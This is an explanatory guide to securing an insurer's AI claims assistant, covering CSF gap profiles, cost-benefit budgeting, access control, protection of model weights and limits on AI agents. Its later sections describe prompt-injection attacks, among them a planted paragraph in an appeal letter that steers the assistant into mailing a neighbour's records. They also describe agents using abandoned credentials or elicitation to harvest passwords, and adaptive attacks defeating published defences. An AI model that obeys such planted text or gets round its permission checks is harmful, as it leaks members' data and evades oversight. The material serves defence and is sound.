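The table shows eight gaps between the insurer's current and target states. A full profile would have more rows, including some on detection and recovery.

| Outcome | Owner | Gap | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02, inventory of software and services | IT asset manager | Two purchased programs have AI features missing from the inventory | A dated inventory, with a check against purchasing records and network traffic |
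| GV.SC-05, security terms in contracts | Head of procurement | The vendor has no duty to announce model changes or report incidents | The signed contract amendment |
| PR.AA-05, access permissions | Claims systems manager | The assistant can open all 2 million member records | A permissions report, and a log of test requests that the system refused |
| PR.DS-01, stored data | Infrastructure manager | The search index holds unencrypted passages from member files | A configuration report covering the index and every copy of it |
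| PR.DS-10, data in use | Privacy officer | The retrieval software sends whole files when a few fields would do | A sample of real prompts that contain only the necessary fields |
| PR.PS-04, logs | Security monitoring manager | Logs omit the files retrieved and the model version | A reconstruction of one past letter from the logs alone |
| PR.DS-11, backups | IT operations manager | Nobody has tried to restore the assistant's instructions, settings and index | The record of a timed restoration |
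| ID.IM-04, incident plans | Claims director | The incident plan omits both the assistant and the vendor | The report of an exercise in which staff disabled the letter program and reached the vendor |

The evidence should show that a practice works. A timed restoration, unlike a written backup policy, shows whether the insurer could have the assistant running again by the next morning. In the incident exercise, staff could rehearse the AI-specific procedures the draft suggests: reducing the model's access to data, tools or networks, using the logs to find the problem, and restoring a stable version.

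Under the quick-start guide, an action plan should state an action, priority, owner, deadline and resources for each improvement. The owner matters most where a gap lies between departments. The security team may assume that the claims department is fixing the logs, while the claims department assumes that the vendor is doing it, and the gap will still be open a year later. Each gap therefore needs one named person with the authority to close it. A committee is a poor choice because each member can assume that another is doing the work.

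### Deciding what to spend

The CSF encourages organisations to weigh costs against benefits but does not explain how. *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) proposes a method that Gordon and Loeb first published in 2002. An organisation estimates the loss from a breach and the chance of one, multiplies them to get the expected loss, and then decides how much to spend based on how far the spending would reduce that loss.

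The calculation needs an assumption about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. One common form is:

S(z,v) = v / (az + 1)^b

Here v is the chance of a breach over a period such as a year at the insurer's current spending, and z is the additional spending. S is the chance of a breach after that additional spending, and a and b describe how effective the spending is. If L is the loss from a breach, the best z minimises the total expected cost, z + S(z,v) × L.

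Suppose the insurer sets v at 0.2, L at $20 million, a at 0.00001 and b at 1. Its expected loss without new spending is 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million. When b is 1, the total cost is lowest at:

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

The product avL is 40 and its square root is about 6.32, so the best amount to spend is about $532,000. The chance of a breach falls to 0.2 / 6.32, or about 3.2%, and the expected loss falls to about $632,000. Including the spending, the insurer's expected cost is about $1.16 million instead of $4 million.

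The insurer stops there because each additional $100,000 reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, from 20% to 10%, which reduces the expected loss by $2 million. The sixth would reduce it by only about $95,000, less than it costs.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of curves including this one, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the insurer, this limit is about $1.47 million. It holds for any values of a and b, so it is useful for rejecting extravagant proposals, but it still depends on v and L.

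All four inputs are guesses. The insurer can estimate L from the number of records and the likely costs of notifying members, legal claims and lost business. It has less evidence for v, because the assistant is new and attacks on such systems are changing quickly. The values of a and b are probably the hardest to estimate, because the insurer would need to know how many breaches a purchase would prevent. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), a summary of a newer paper by the same three authors, lists these difficulties and advises updating the inputs as new information arrives.

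The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Original values (the first $100,000 halves the chance) | $532,000 | 3.2% |
| The loss is $40 million | $794,000 | 2.2% |
| The initial chance is 10% | $347,000 | 2.2% |
| The first $10,000 halves the chance (a = 0.0001) | $190,000 | 1.0% |
| The first $1 million halves the chance (a = 0.000001) | $1,000,000 | 10.0% |
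| The first $2 million halves the chance (a = 0.0000005) | $828,000 | 14.1% |

The last row uses the value of a in the numerical example by Gordon and colleagues. Compared with the original values, the insurer would spend over 50% more and still face more than four times the chance of a breach. As security measures become less effective, the best amount to spend first rises, because the insurer needs more of them, and then falls as they stop being worth the money. If halving the chance of a breach cost $4 million or more, the best amount of additional spending would be zero.

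Small errors in the budget matter much less. With the original values, spending either $400,000 or $700,000 gives the insurer a total expected cost of about $1.2 million, about 3% above the minimum. The insurer should therefore focus on improving its estimates of a, v and L, and treat the resulting budget as a range. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), an earlier paper by the same authors, presents the intuition behind the formulas as a useful guide for organisations.

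The method also has limits that better estimates would not remove. With b at 1, the best spending depends only on the product of v and L, so a 20% chance of losing $20 million and a 2% chance of losing $200 million justify the same budget. A small insurer that could not survive the larger loss would have good reason to spend more. A company may also count only its own costs, although members suffer when their diagnoses become public. Maryland Smith Research notes that including such costs to others would bring spending closer to the efficient level for society. If the insurer valued the harm to members at another $20 million, its best spending would rise to the $794,000 in the table.

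Gordon and colleagues use the method to choose among the CSF's tiers. In their example, reaching Tier 1 costs $100,000 and reaching Tier 2 costs $1 million, so the insurer's $532,000 would put it at Tier 1. Moving to Tier 2 would raise its total expected cost by about $199,000, which would be worthwhile only if it brought at least that much in other benefits, such as contracts with employers that require Tier 2. This is only an illustration, because the tier costs are invented and tiers usually describe a whole organisation.

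The insurer still has to divide the total budget among the eight gaps. Gordon and colleagues suggest grouping the information by its value and chance of a breach, then spending where the money reduces the expected loss most. The insurer would probably start by narrowing the assistant's permissions and sending fewer fields to the model, since both protect the most sensitive records and may need little new equipment.

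### Carrying out the plan and updating the profile

As the owners close their gaps, the insurer updates the current profile and checks whether the remaining risk is within the limits it set. The quick-start guide describes this as a continuing cycle in which a new risk can change the plan, the profile or the limits.

If the vendor replaces the model, earlier test results may no longer apply, even when the insurer has changed nothing. Megas and colleagues warn that it can be impossible to predict the effects of even a small change without making it and testing the result. The insurer should therefore try a new version on a set of old claims before clerks use it. A new data source or tool should also prompt a review, because either could change the assistant's sensitivity or the harm it could do.

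AI can help with the documentation. In August 2026, NIST published a preliminary draft guide on using generative AI for CSF analysis and reporting, with comments open until October 15. According to *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026), the guide contains prompts that turn ordinary language into CSF material, along with a fictitious company's files for practice. Its three use cases are reviewing policies, describing the current state and planning the target state.

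This could save the insurer many hours of sorting documents under 106 outcomes. But a language model that reads only the insurer's policies may record an intention as a current practice. For example, it may report that the company reviews permissions every quarter when nobody has done so for a year. The owner of each row should therefore check that row against the required evidence. The insurer also has to choose the AI service carefully, because the finished profile lists the insurer's weaknesses and the prompts would contain much of that information.

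## Controlling who can reach models, training data and records

The insurer's assistant can open all 2 million member records, and restricting that access is probably the first priority. Clerks, database administrators, backup programs and the vendor's engineers can also reach sensitive data. Most of the decades-old methods for controlling access by people and ordinary programs work for AI systems with little change. The main exception is retrieval, because a search by meaning ignores permissions unless someone builds them in. AI agents need further limits because they choose their own actions.

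### Accounts, permissions and reviews

Every person and program needs an identity, which in practice means its own account. Companies often neglect this for programs. If the insurer's search software and its nightly backup share an account, the log may show that the account opened 40,000 files at 2 a.m., but not whether the backup or an intruder opened them. Fewer than half of organisations actively secure the accounts of programs, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

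Authentication checks that whoever is using an account is its rightful user. A clerk might need a password and a physical security key. A program can use a credential that expires within an hour, which is much safer than a permanent key pasted into a script, because anyone who finds the script can use that key for years.

Authorisation determines what the account may then do. The simplest rules are based on role, so everyone in dental claims can open every dental file. A finer rule also depends on the particular request, so a clerk can open a member's file only while she is handling a claim from that member. This protects members better, but it requires accurate records of who is handling which claim. If those records are often wrong, clerks will be unable to do their work and managers will start granting exceptions.

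The table applies these ideas to four parts of an AI system. For each part, it lists a task that two people should share and some problems to look for in periodic reviews.

| Part | Who needs access | Task to split between two people | What to look for in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Programs that run or train the model, and a few engineers | Copying the weights to another system | Engineers who have changed teams; copies outside the main storage |
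| Training data | Staff who select it and programs that prepare it | Proposing a new source and approving it | Contractors whose projects have ended; forgotten copies on research machines |
| Prompts | The clerk who asks, and the few staff who maintain the standing instructions | Editing the standing instructions and putting them into use | Former project staff who can still edit the instructions |
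| Logs | Investigators, and the software that writes entries | Running a system and deleting its logs | Developers who received access to fix one fault and kept it |

Permission to read and permission to change should be decided separately. For model weights, read access is usually the greater risk, because a thief needs only a copy. For training data, someone who can add documents could plant a backdoor even without permission to read any. An administrator who can alter the logs can hide what he did on other systems, so the insurer should send log entries to a separate system that he does not run.

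Access reviews tend to fail because reviewers get bored. A manager who receives a list of 300 permissions every quarter will probably approve them all in a few minutes. The insurer could instead send the manager only the permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. Some of these may still be necessary, such as emergency access during an outage, but the list would be short enough to read.

### Checking permissions before a search

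Retrieval software typically splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a clerk asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest numbers, perhaps ten of them, regardless of who the clerk is.

The insurer should therefore check permissions before the search. The software looks up which files the clerk may open and ranks only passages from those files, so she is allowed to see all ten results.

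Some systems fetch passages first and then filter out those the user may not see, which is easier to add to an existing product. Suppose a clerk may see 5% of the files, spread evenly through the results, and the system fetches ten passages per query. About 60% of queries (0.95 to the tenth power) will return nothing, even if a file the clerk may see contains a good answer that ranked eleventh. The system would have to fetch 59 passages to reduce the share of empty results to 5%, and 200 to supply ten permitted passages on average.

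Real files are not spread evenly, so a dental clerk who asks about crowns will do better than this, and a clerk who asks something unusual for her department will do worse. Filtering afterwards can still be secure if it happens before the passages reach the model. The main danger is that staff complain that the assistant finds nothing, and someone widens their permissions to fix this.

A third approach is to give the model every passage and instruct it to use only those the clerk may see. This does not control access, because the model has the forbidden text in its input and nothing outside the model prevents it from repeating that text. The model may usually comply, but a hidden instruction in a physiotherapy bill could cause it not to. The passages would also already have gone to the vendor and into both companies' logs, whatever the model answered.

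Several details decide whether a check before the search actually works:

- The software has to search with the clerk's permissions. If it uses the assistant's own account, it can see all 2 million records. It should also take the clerk's identity from her login, since anyone can type "I am the claims director" into a prompt.
- Permissions have to be current. If the insurer copies them into the search index overnight, a clerk who moves off a case at 9 a.m. can search it for the rest of the day. Storing only the claim number with each passage, and looking up who is handling the claim when a question comes in, avoids the delay.
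- Copies need the same rules as originals. If the assistant saves an answer and reuses it when another clerk asks something similar, the second clerk may receive details from a file she cannot open.

Applying a strict filter before the search can also make it miss relevant passages, because many search indexes save time by examining only part of the collection. The insurer could build a separate index for each department, or search every permitted file and accept slower answers.

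### How common missing controls are

The best-known figures on AI access controls come from IBM's annual breach study. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, 2026). The researchers conducted 3,558 interviews across 16 countries and regions (Emerging Europe, *Policy without control*, 2026).

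About one in five organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications, and IBM found that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. A year earlier, IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) put the figures at 13% and 97%.

Only 40% of all the organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data, so the 92% should be compared with the rate among the rest of the sample. If access controls meant the same thing in both questions, about 110 of the roughly 120 organisations with an AI breach lacked them (92%), compared with about 250 of the other 480 (52%).

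The IBM study does not prove that the missing controls caused the breaches. A company that has just been breached is likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper", and a company that neglects access control may also neglect much else. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study provides little evidence about companies that avoided one. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that IBM sponsored, analysed and published the research and sells products that the findings favour.

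The most common causes were cloud configuration errors and compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), at 27% each. Knowing these causes is more useful to the insurer than the headline figure, because they are faults in systems around the model that the insurer's staff already know how to secure.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

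The vendor has a different problem, because a thief who copies the model's weights once can keep them permanently. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each corresponding to a kind of attacker.

| Level | Whom the system could probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
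| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state institutions |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and recommends preliminary benchmarks for the security levels. Many of the attacks don't involve hacking the model's servers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and going through vendors with access to information. Good authentication does little to stop a bribed engineer who logs in properly.

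The highest level now has a draft overlay on SP 800-53, though NIST did not write it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware.

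In this design, the developer's research network has no connection to the outside world. The network includes "weight enclaves", which contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Nobody can program interactively in an enclave, and all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights (control AC-3(2), dual authorisation), and one of them must hold the highest of five internal clearances. In the most restricted rooms, two cleared people must be present at all times.

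New training data must stay in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help. This matters for access control because dual authorisation fails if a foreign state has recruited both authorisers.

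No leading developer appears to claim SL5. The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach it within six months of deciding to adopt it. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted some similar measures under its own standard, ASL-3, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. It aimed these mainly at non-state attackers. Outsiders can do little to check such statements, so the insurer would do better to ask its vendor which controls are in place than which level it has reached.

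### Limiting how fast weights can leave

The SL5 draft also includes a cap on the rate at which data can leave an enclave. This control suits AI unusually well because weights are very large and a model's answers are small, so a developer can hinder theft of the weights without stopping the model from being useful. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected.

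A thief could copy 800 GB of weights in about 13 minutes at 1 GB per second, but would need just over nine days at 1 MB per second. The slower rate gives monitoring software time to raise an alarm and staff time to disconnect the enclave.

The margin is smaller for a company with many customers. If 20,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens (word fragments) per second and about 4 bytes per token, the legitimate traffic is 4 MB per second. If outgoing traffic were capped at that rate, a thief who could use the full amount would need 2.3 days to copy out the weights. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would reduce this to about 14 hours. The SL5 draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls where this is not so. It suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's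 reasoning text and combining results inside the enclave.

A patient thief could use a tenth of the 1 MB cap and hide among ordinary traffic for 93 days, so the developer has to watch totals over months as well as sudden peaks. A developer with several enclaves has to add up the traffic from all of them, because a thief could take a different part of the weights from each. Under the draft, larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which again requires two trustworthy people.

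The insurer can use the same idea for records. If no clerk can open more than 200 files a day, an attacker with one stolen account would need 10,000 working days to copy all 2 million. The attacker could still do serious harm with 200 well-chosen files.

### Two incidents in October 2026

On October 26, 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had gained access to Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral said they reached salary and job-offer information, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

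Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached model weights, source code, customer conversations or Claude's responses. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Nobody has named the vendors or the flaws, so it is unclear which control failed.

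The other case concerns an insider. On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into a television in an executive conference room, and on October 9 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but no court has ruled on the charge.

According to the complaint, the employee had no authority to use the conference room, which had no camera when someone installed the listening device. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that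 the device's contents were encrypted. What it captured is not public.

As far as the two companies know, nobody reached the weights. This is a mildly encouraging sign that weights are kept separate from ordinary office systems, but as far as anyone has disclosed, neither incident involved a determined attempt to get from those systems to the weights. Both did involve places where staff discuss how to build models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 report, says that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some technical insights. It proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting such know-how, which a company cannot lock in an enclave because its employees carry it in their heads.

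Physical access belongs in the profile for the same reason. The CSF covers it in outcome PR.AA-06, which a team working on software permissions could easily leave to the building manager. The Anthropic case suggests that the insurer's contract should also address which of the vendor's suppliers can see customer information. Even if the vendor secures its model, a support ticket in another company's help-desk software could reveal a member's diagnosis to that company.

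### What strict control costs researchers

Researchers work quickly partly because they can try things without asking permission. According to the FAR.AI talk *Security*, developers' staff sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expects companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres. In an SL5 enclave, a researcher would have to wait for testing and a signature to change one line of code. Training across several sites might become impractical, because enclaves are not allowed to connect directly by network and large transfers between them have to go by physical drive.

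The enclave's restrictions would also hinder some safety research. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, often needs direct access to the weights, and the draft places this research inside the enclave, where all the restrictions apply.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by letting unreviewed experiments run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments. This seems sensible, since a researcher who needs only a model's answers does not need its weights. The controls also differ greatly in how much they would disrupt research. Bulk copying of weights is probably rare, so requiring a second person's approval for it would delay few people, but signing every program that accesses the weights would affect some researchers every day. A developer that does not yet face a state's full attention could reasonably require the approvals now and prepare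 for signing, so long as it does not put off the buildings and hardware, which it cannot obtain quickly.

### When anyone can download the weights

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so enclaves and transfer limits serve no purpose for those files. The FAR.AI talk sets these models aside as "a whole other situation". Their developers may still want to protect the model before release, along with its training data and methods.

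If the insurer replaced its vendor's model with an open one on its own servers, it would not need to keep the weights secret, but it would have more of the system to secure itself. Its main concern with the weights would be tampering, because an altered copy could contain a backdoor. It would have to check the downloaded files against the developer's published signature or checksum and limit who could replace them. If it then trained the model further on past claims, it would have to keep the new weights secret, because the model could have memorised details from those claims.

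The insurer would keep the prompts and logs, so the vendor's staff could no longer read them. The retrieval store would still need the same permission checks. IBM found similar rates of security incidents for open-source and vendor-supplied models, so the choice between them seems to matter less than how well a company controls access to the models it runs.

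## Limiting what AI agents may do

Checking permissions before a search keeps the insurer's assistant from fetching files that the clerk isn't allowed to open. It does not limit what the assistant does with the files she can open, and the assistant can send letters and propose payments. An ordinary program with the same access would be less worrying, because its programmers decided in advance what it does with each file. An agent chooses its next step based on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers.

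### The confused deputy

Suppose a member appeals against a refused dental claim and uploads a letter in which one paragraph instructs the AI assistant to enclose her neighbour's treatment history with the reply. The clerk who asks the assistant to draft the reply also handles the neighbour's claim, so the retrieval software lets the assistant open both files. If the assistant follows the instruction, the neighbour's records go out in the post even though every permission check has passed.

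Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use authority that the outsider lacks. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

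A programmer can fix that compiler by making it check whether the user may write to the file he named. The check works because the file name arrives separately from other input. But the member's letter and the clerk's request both reach the model as text, so no such check is possible inside the model. The insurer must therefore limit the assistant from outside, by giving it only the authority the clerk's current task needs and by checking each action before it happens.

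### A separate identity for each agent

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper covers ways to identify an agent, authorise it, link it to the user it acts for, log its actions and track where its input came from. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

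The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it a user's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on those responses, calls this a common pattern and warns that it destroys accountability. If the assistant logged in as the clerk, the log would show that she had sent the neighbour's records, and she would have trouble proving that she had not. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Megas and colleagues similarly advise that AI systems may need their own accounts.

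Separate accounts also make it easier to stop one agent while the others keep running. If the insurer buys a second agent to check invoices and it misbehaves, IT staff can disable its account without interrupting the claims assistant. The claims director, who is responsible for the assistant's actions, would approve what the assistant's account can do and which systems it can access. This follows advice that Enterprise Security Tech quotes in a report on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners.

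The coding assistant used by the insurer's developers is harder to limit, because it may run on a laptop under the developer's own account. It can then do anything the developer can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them took an action. NIST expects such local agents to remain in use and suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can run code but has little access to anything else.

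The insurer has even less control over its members' agents. A member might give a personal AI agent her website password and ask it to file a claim, and the insurer might not be able to tell the agent from her. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later work. Until there is a standard for such agents, the insurer can at least require fresh confirmation from the member before anyone changes her address or bank account.

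### Credentials for one clerk and one task

An account identifies the assistant, but it should not carry standing permission to open every file. When the clerk opens the dental appeal, the insurer's access system can issue the assistant a token, a small digital pass that the other systems check. The token would contain:

- the assistant's identity and the clerk's
- the claim number
- the permitted actions, such as reading this member's file and drafting a letter
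- an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away.

The clerk has permission to open the neighbour's file, but this token covers only the appeal, so the file system denies the assistant access even if the planted paragraph leads it to try. The planted paragraph could still affect the appeal itself, for instance by making the assistant describe the member's case too favourably.

Many companies give an agent a permanent key to each service. According to NIST, such a key usually gives access to the whole service. Most tokens give narrower access but, like these keys, work for anyone who obtains a copy. A newer method, proof of possession, ties the token to a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

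Most of the necessary standards already exist. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act for a user without the user's password. They note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, relies on OAuth. Older OAuth tokens tend to carry broad permissions such as "read files". NIST points to an extension that allows much narrower requests, and to work on tokens that carry fewer permissions as one agent passes a job to another. If the claims assistant sends the member's letter to a translation agent, that agent should receive the letter but no access to her file.

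Issuing a task token requires knowing in advance what the task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. The insurer can manage this because most claims follow a few patterns. It would be much harder for a research agent that might need any of a hundred databases.

### Tools, approvals and logs

The next limit is an allowlist, which names the only tools the assistant may use. Approving a tool by name is not enough, because a tool that can send any letter to any address is dangerous even if the list is short. The rules therefore also have to cover what the assistant passes to each tool.

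| Tool | Rule that ordinary software enforces | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Only the claim in the token | None |
| Search policy documents | Reading only | None |
| Send a letter | Only to the address on file; no data about other members | Clerk, if the letter contains medical details |
| Propose a payment | Only to a bank account already on file; no more than the amount billed | A second employee, always |
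| Change bank details | Not available to the assistant | Staff do this in another system |

The last row matters because an attacker can combine tools that look harmless on their own. If the assistant could change bank details, an attacker could make it replace the account on file with their own and then propose a payment to that account, which would satisfy the payment rule.

Agents may also find ways around the rules in the table. NIST warns that they can try unexpected paths to a goal, exploit vulnerabilities or use abandoned credentials. The assistant could bypass the table with an old database password left in a file on its server, so the insurer needs to remove such passwords before it relies on the rules.

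Whoever approves a payment has to see what it will actually do. Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the proposed transaction, showing the payee, amount and account. If the model writes the description, a planted instruction that changes the payment could also change the description. Under separation of duties, neither the assistant nor the clerk whose session produced the proposal may approve it. SpruceID, a company that makes digital identity software, recommends that an agent's request for extra permission make sense to a reader who has not followed the task. That would help a supervisor who sees 40 proposals at the end of the day.

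The insurer should also forbid the assistant from asking clerks for passwords. MCP's elicitation mechanism lets an agent request more information from its user. This is useful when a claim lacks a date, but NIST notes that an agent could also use it to collect credentials and impersonate the user.

The logs have to connect each action to a person. The insurer's profile already calls for logs of the files retrieved and the model version. For each letter, the insurer would add the assistant's identity, the clerk, the claim, the tool call, the rule that allowed it and any approver. Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments or change contracts while the audit log looks legitimate. If the insurer logged only tool calls, an investigator would see an ordinary letter about an ordinary appeal. The list of retrieved files would lead the investigator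 to the planted paragraph.

NIST has yet to turn these ideas into detailed instructions. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's NCCoE, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and offers a summary of the responses. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in a series. The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples on commercial products, which would save the insurer much design work.

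### Three defences against prompt injection

Identity and permissions reduce the harm from an injection. Researchers have also tried to stop injections from working, and many test their defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published it in 2024 with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, in which an attacker plants text to divert the agent. It measures the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

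*Filters and training* are meant to stop an agent from following planted instructions. A filter is a program that checks each document for such instructions before the agent reads it. Training rewards the model for ignoring commands in documents. With no defence, an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, completed 69% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, and 48% of attacks succeeded. A filter reduced successful attacks to 8%, but the agent completed only 41% of the tasks, largely because the filter also blocked harmless text.

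If the insurer received 5,000 documents a day and its filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to check 50 harmless bills and letters every day. For example, the filter might flag a doctor's note that reads "please send the full history to the surgeon" because it contains an instruction, even though the instruction is legitimate.

*Permission policies* restrict an agent's actions without changing the model. In a simple version tested on AgentDojo, the agent chose its tools for a task before reading any outside text and could not use others afterwards. About 7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 72% of tasks, slightly more than without the defence. The policy is weak when an attack needs only the tools the task requires, as in 17% of the security tests. The dental appeal is such a case because the clerk does want a letter.

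Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) deals with this by checking the contents of each tool call. A developer writes rules such as "send letters only to the address on file", and a program outside the model blocks any call that breaks them. On AgentDojo, Progent with hand-written rules reduced successful attacks from about 40% to zero, and the agent stayed about as useful as before. The researchers could study the benchmark's tools and tasks when they wrote the rules, but an insurer with hundreds of unusual cases a week would probably write some rules too loosely and others too tightly.

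*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, an agent design that separates instructions from data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a small program of steps. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a policy before each action.

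If the clerk asked CaMeL to summarise the appeal and send an acknowledgement, the first model would plan the steps without seeing the letter, and the second would read the letter and return a summary. A planted paragraph could make the summary false, but it could not add a step that opens the neighbour's file. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It suits tasks whose steps are clear at the start. If the clerk asks the assistant to "do whatever this letter requires", the plan depends on the untrusted text, and separating the models gives much less protection.

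| Defence on AgentDojo | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 69%, 41% | 48%, 8% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 69%, 72% | 48%, 7% |
| Progent | About the same | About 40%, 0% |
| CaMeL | 84%, 77% | Its design blocks actions that break the policy; false summaries remain possible |

The studies used different models, so small differences between the rows mean little. The filter's loss of usefulness is large enough to take seriously, though better filters have probably appeared since 2024.

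### Attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark overstates security because real attackers change their text when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions). The defences were mostly filters, special prompts and training methods. The attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

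Progent and CaMeL were not among the 12, so the study does not compare them directly, but there is good reason to expect them to resist attacks better. An attacker who rewrites a letter a thousand times may eventually get the model to request a forbidden payment, but the program that refuses the payment does not process the letter. The attacker would have to find a harmful action that the rules permit, and the insurer can look for those gaps itself.

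Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes results against an adaptive attacker. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, whose rates may be lower. The gap between the two settings suggests that the insurer should test its own assistant, because a vendor's result for coding is weak evidence of how safely an assistant reads claims letters.

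### Why repeated attempts matter

A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and about 63% for 100. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10%, but it is still about 63% for 1,000 attempts. Uploading another letter takes a claimant almost no effort, and a criminal group could use many accounts.

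Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given attackers an 86% chance of breaching Opus 4.6 within ten attempts and made success practically certain within 200. The measured rate within 200 attempts was only 78.6%, probably because some scenarios resisted every variation. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to show that repetition raises the risk, but it does not reliably predict the results for any one system.

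Limiting the damage each attack can do protects the insurer better than filtering, because the limit still holds when attacks are repeated. Suppose 100 planted letters arrive. A filter that stops 99% of them lets one through on average, and if the assistant can open every file, that one letter puts 2 million records at risk. If the insurer instead has no filter but each token covers only the claim at hand, with perhaps three files, then even 100 successful letters could reach only 300 files, most of them from the attackers' own claims.

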